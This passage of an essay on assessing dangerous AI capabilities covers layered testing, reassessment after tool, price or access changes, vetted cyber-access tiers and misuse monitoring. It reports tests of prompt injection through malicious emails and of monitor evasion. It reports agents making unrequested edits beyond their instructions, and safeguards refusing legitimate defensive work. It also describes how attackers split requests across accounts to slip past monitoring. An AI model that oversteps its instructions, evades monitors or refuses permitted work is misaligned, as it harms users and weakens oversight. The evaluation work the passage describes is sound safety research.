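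Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company produces 20 model versions in a year. A screen costs $5,000, a system test $100,000 and a team trial $2 million. Running the system test and the team trial on every version would cost $42 million. If eight versions need a system test and one needs a trial, the layered procedure costs $100,000 for screening all 20 versions, $800,000 for system tests and $2 million for the trial, or $2.9 million in total.

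The agent in the ticket example would go through the first three steps. Its 20% success rate is far above the 3% threshold, so the company must add protections. A trial isn't necessary, because the agent carries out the whole theft alone.

### When the results disagree

| Screen | System test | Team trial | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High, found by random check | None | Add protections and lower the screen's cut-off |
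| High | Low | None yet | Find the step that failed; run a trial if a person could do it |
| High | Low | Uplift above the threshold | Add protections aimed at that kind of user |
| High | High | No significant uplift | Keep the protections |

A company is most likely to object to the last row, because it has paid for a trial that seems to clear its model. But a trial measures what a particular group of people did with the AI, and an attacker can let the system work alone. In the ticket example, a trial with 200 people using the chatbot would almost certainly show no significant effect, even though the agent would succeed one time in five.

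A trial that finds no effect can justify a narrower claim when it tested only part of the attack. Suppose an AI writes excellent laboratory plans, but novices following them do no better than novices with a search engine. The plans are still a reason to protect the model from misuse by trained biologists. But the company could reasonably drop a measure aimed only at novices, provided the trial used current tools and the upper end of its uncertainty interval is below the threshold.

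A low system test doesn't clear a model either, because a team can outperform both its members and the AI when each is good at what the other can't do. If an attack needs every step to work, its chance of success is the product of the chances for the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones worked. With invented rates for an attack in two steps:

| | Write the attack program | Persuade an employee to run it | Whole attack |
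|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| System alone | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Team, each doing its better step | 80% | 60% | 48% |

The system does worse than the unaided person on the whole attack, but the team succeeds eight times as often as the person. An assessor who looked only at the system's overall success rate would miss this. System tests should therefore report a success rate for every step, so that an assessor can see where a person might make up for the AI's weakness before paying for a trial. The team's 48% is an optimistic estimate because real teams lose time and information when handing over work, and novices may not know which steps to leave to the AI.

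A person can also contribute something other than skill, such as the restricted assets that Goemans and colleagues discuss. A more ordinary case is a dishonest employee with a valid login. The developer can measure how much the login matters by testing the system with and without one.

### Speed and responsibility

Companies that release a model within weeks of finishing it can still use all four layers, because only the team trial takes months, and neither the release nor the protections have to wait for it. The developer can finish the screen in a day or two and the system test within the usual release schedule. Where a trial is necessary, the company should protect the model as if it had crossed the threshold until the results arrive. Some companies will then pay for safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and some customers will have legitimate requests refused. Regular large trials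 of the kind METR proposes would reduce these drawbacks.

A wider unit could also let everyone blame someone else. If the danger comes from a model, a scaffold and a user together, the developer can point to the builder, and the builder to the user. The law can prevent this by assigning each duty to whoever controls the relevant part:

- The model's developer runs the screen and the system tests with public scaffolds. It gives builders the results and a copy of the test.
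- The builder of a covered agent runs the same test on the finished product. If the agent crosses the threshold, the builder must add protections and tell the developer.
- A host that can see the account must cut off a customer once it knows that the customer is attacking networks without permission.

Under this arrangement, the 12-person firm would have to test its agent before selling it, and report that the agent breaks into far more practice networks than the model did in the developer's tests. The developer would still have to test the model honestly, and couldn't avoid that duty by blaming the firm. Unique identifiers for agents, which Goemans and colleagues mention as possible infrastructure, could help investigators trace an attack to the right product and operator.

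The arrangement fails when somebody downloads open weights and builds a private agent, because there is no seller or host. Before publishing the model, the developer can test it on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards and improve the scaffold, and can then decide not to publish it. After publication, protection depends on what Goemans and colleagues call societal resilience. For example, DNA suppliers can screen their orders, and the ticket seller can fix the flaw in its refund system.

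## Reassessing when tools, access or users change

A test result applies to a model with particular tools, a particular budget and particular users. All of these can change after release while the weights stay the same, so a company that tested its system in January may be selling a different one by June. An assessor then has to decide which of the old results still hold.

### How a result expires

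New tools are the most obvious reason to test again. An agent that could only read a company's public web pages poses different risks once it can log in, send email or run code.

A price cut is easier to overlook because the product looks the same. In September 2026, Anthropic cut the charge for reusing input that Claude has already processed by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Agents repeatedly reread their earlier work, so this makes long runs cheaper. If reused input accounted for $6 of a $10 run, the run would now cost $4 + $1.50 = $5.50, and an attacker with $100 could afford 18 attempts instead of 10. If each attempt independently succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success rises from 40% to 60%.

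The users can change too. A network-testing agent gets the same score whether its maker sells it only to banks' security teams or to anyone with a credit card, but the wider group probably includes more people who would misuse it. If the maker switches off the filters for some customers, its earlier tests of those filters no longer apply to those customers.

An assessor can keep an old result if the change doesn't affect anything the test depended on. For example, a capability test run with safeguards off is still valid after the company relaxes its filters, but not after the model gets a new tool.

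### A change log for the assessor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a dated list of revisions, including new appendices and health scores that OpenAI corrected after finding a misconfigured test. That list tracks the document. An assessor also needs one that tracks the system, with the settings before and after each change. The 12-person firm with the network-attacking agent might keep this log, in which the weights never change:

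| Date | Change | Reopen the test? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | New colours and menus | No |
| 20 January | Cost of a run falls by 45% | Recalculate the attacker's odds; retest if longer runs become affordable |
| 3 February | Agent gets a browser and an email account | Yes, the system test |
| 17 February | Filters come off for 40 vetted testers | Yes, for the remaining safeguards and the vetting; keep the capability result if testers had safeguards off |
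| 10 March | Sales open to individuals | Rewrite the threat scenario, then check whether the old test fits it |
| 2 April | A public scaffold beats the firm's own by 20 points | Yes, using that scaffold |
| 21 April | Testers learn that a tool had failed in January's test | Yes, every affected run |
| 6 May | A customer uses the agent in a real theft | Yes, starting with the steps the thief used |

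The firm should compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, not just with the previous one, so that small gains can't build up unnoticed. It should also log who decided that an old result still applied, and why.

### What OpenAI retested for dots

OpenAI added an appendix on dots to the system card on 29 September 2026, 26 days after it released Astra. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, follows up by email, text message and Slack, and can delegate tasks to other agents. A new setting guides how long a dot works.

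OpenAI ran some of the same tests on Astra in dots and in Codex, its coding agent. This is a good design because any difference in the results comes from the software and its settings rather than the model's weights.

| Area | What OpenAI did for dots |
|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in emails | New tests |
| Staying within the user's instructions | Repeated old tests and added new ones |
| Evading monitors | Repeated selected tests |
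| Cyber safeguards | Compared dots with Codex |
| Biological and chemical capability | Carried over Astra's High rating |
| Cybersecurity capability | Carried over Astra's Critical rating |

Most of the repeated tests showed little change. The safeguards blocked 92% of exploit-development and red-teaming requests in both products. In the email test, dots received 16,600 malicious messages across 100 simulated inboxes, and none succeeded. If each inbox counts as one trial, that result is still consistent with attackers succeeding in up to about 3% of inboxes.

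The new tests found violations that a test of single tasks would have missed. OpenAI gave dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, and often changed what the agent was allowed to do without saying so. Moderate violations, such as an unrequested edit to a shared document, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% of samples with ten. No sample contained a severe violation. But dots are for continuous work, and if each block of five tasks carried an independent 8.6% risk, a run with 100 tasks in between would contain at least one moderate violation 83% of the time (1 − 0.914²⁰).

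OpenAI published no new capability tests in biology or cybersecurity for dots. Carrying over the cyber rating was reasonable because Critical is already the highest level, although a new test could have shown whether dots make attacks cheaper. The biology rating needed more justification because it was High and could still rise to Critical. In biology, Critical includes AI that can complete the work without human help when connected to laboratory equipment, and an agent that works for days and sends its own emails is closer to that description than a chatbot is. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the rating would not change, but it should have stated them.

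### One model with several levels of access

Vetted-access programmes give approved users a version of a model that refuses less, because safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might block even tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

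OpenAI's cyber programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can apply for Blue, which is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking repairs. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Only approved businesses can join Red, which is for attacking systems they own or have permission to test. Neither tier allows a company to pass its access on to customers.

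Access can change what Astra does far more than most scaffolds do. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for exploits that demonstrate a flaw under standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue's permissions. Blue removes only some of the restrictions, since Astra with those permissions fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. OpenAI can also move accounts it considers risky to a stricter version, which refuses many requests that ordinary users can make.

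A tier's name doesn't reliably identify the system. The 92% comes from the September system card, but OpenAI's current help page lists Astra with standard safeguards for Blue customers and reduced refusals only for Red. A reader who combined the two would greatly overestimate what Blue customers can now get from Astra. An assessor should record the actual permissions and the date.

For security work, vetted users get Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026:

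| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

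Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and confirm that they run background checks. Every tier bans extortion, mass destruction of data and some other uses.

Anthropic also approves each outside service separately. A security firm's staff can use the model for clients if clients receive only finished work that staff have reviewed. A product that lets customers prompt the model directly isn't yet eligible. The 12-person firm would therefore need Anthropic's permission to sell an agent built on its access through the programme, even though no AI law requires anyone to test the finished agent.

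Access for biology research works similarly. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from vetted organisations, which must describe themselves and their planned work. For a separate programme, *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the things OpenAI considers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to a dedicated verification programme.

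Fewer users do not necessarily mean less risk. In this invented example, the same model is available in a public version and a vetted one:

| Version | Users | Malicious users | Chance that each succeeds | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, with filters | 1,000,000 | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Vetted, with weak checks | 5,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Vetted, with strong checks | 5,000 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |

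Whether the vetted version is safer depends on the checks, so an assessor has to test those as well. The assessor could submit false applications and see how many the company approves, or try to take over an approved account, since OpenAI's threat model includes stolen identities of trusted users.

The number of users in an access tier also grows. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in April 2026 and later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5, by then more than two months old, was available in another product and would soon be in partners' tools. By October, independent researchers could apply for Mythos-class models. Each expansion may have been sensible, but a risk estimate based on the users in April would not cover the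 wider group in October.

### When the rules require a new assessment

Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it also publishes an analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of concluding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has analysed.

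Both cases require a new or newly assessed model, so neither would clearly apply if Anthropic put an existing model into an always-on agent or gave more customers a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says it will report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, generally in the next Risk Report. But each report need only cover the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months.

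An earlier version of the policy dealt with gradual improvement more directly. From October 2024, Anthropic reassessed its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing, or after six months of improvements made since the main training run. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that testing so often left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

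The EU's rules depend more on whether the risk has changed. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to keep evaluating a model throughout its life and checking whether their safeguards work. They send regulators a Model Report before release and update it as risks change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the code, reasons to update the report include access to more tools, more computing per answer and new uses of the model in AI systems. An agent like dots could therefore require an updated report even if the model's weights stay the same.

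That is a better trigger than the release of a new model, but the developer has to notice the change and judge it important. Anthropic's fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing, so a good rule would include both the trigger and a schedule. Changes are harder to notice when another firm builds the always-on agent. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, includes independent external assessors in its section on monitoring after release. They could try scaffolds the developer hasn't seen.

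### Monitoring benchmarks and misuse

Public benchmarks can show, with little effort, that a test is out of date. If the original assessor got 40% on a coding benchmark and someone later gets 60% with the same model and a free scaffold, the assessor should repeat the dangerous-capability tests with that scaffold. This method stops working once scores approach the maximum. Astra already scores 100% on ExploitBench, so no scaffold can raise that score.

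A broad benchmark can also hide a difference in access. On a science benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. Those scores alone don't show how much more biology work Mythos allows vetted users to do.

Companies that host their models can look for misuse directly. OpenAI checks Astra conversations for biological and cyber content, sends suspicious ones to a second AI that can block the answer, and reviews accounts that reach certain risk levels. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default to monitor for safety. But attackers can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests across several accounts or products. The number of cases found also depends on how hard a company looks, so if the number doubles after the company improves its filters, that doesn't show that misuse has doubled.

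None of this monitoring covers someone who runs open weights on a private computer, because the developer can't see the requests or the scaffold. Victims and investigators may find traces of an attack without being able to tell which model helped. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weak evidence that an open model is safe, and if reassessment depends on such reports, an old assessment could stay in place for years.

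Open-weight models should be reassessed on a regular schedule. For example, the developer or a public institute could test the published model and any modified versions that people have shared every six months, using the best free scaffolds and current computing prices. Because the original weights are fixed, the assessor can separate gains due to new software and cheaper computing from gains due to further training. The developer can't recall the model if the risk has grown, but software makers and DNA suppliers can use the results to decide which defences to strengthen, and the developer can consider them before publishing its next model.
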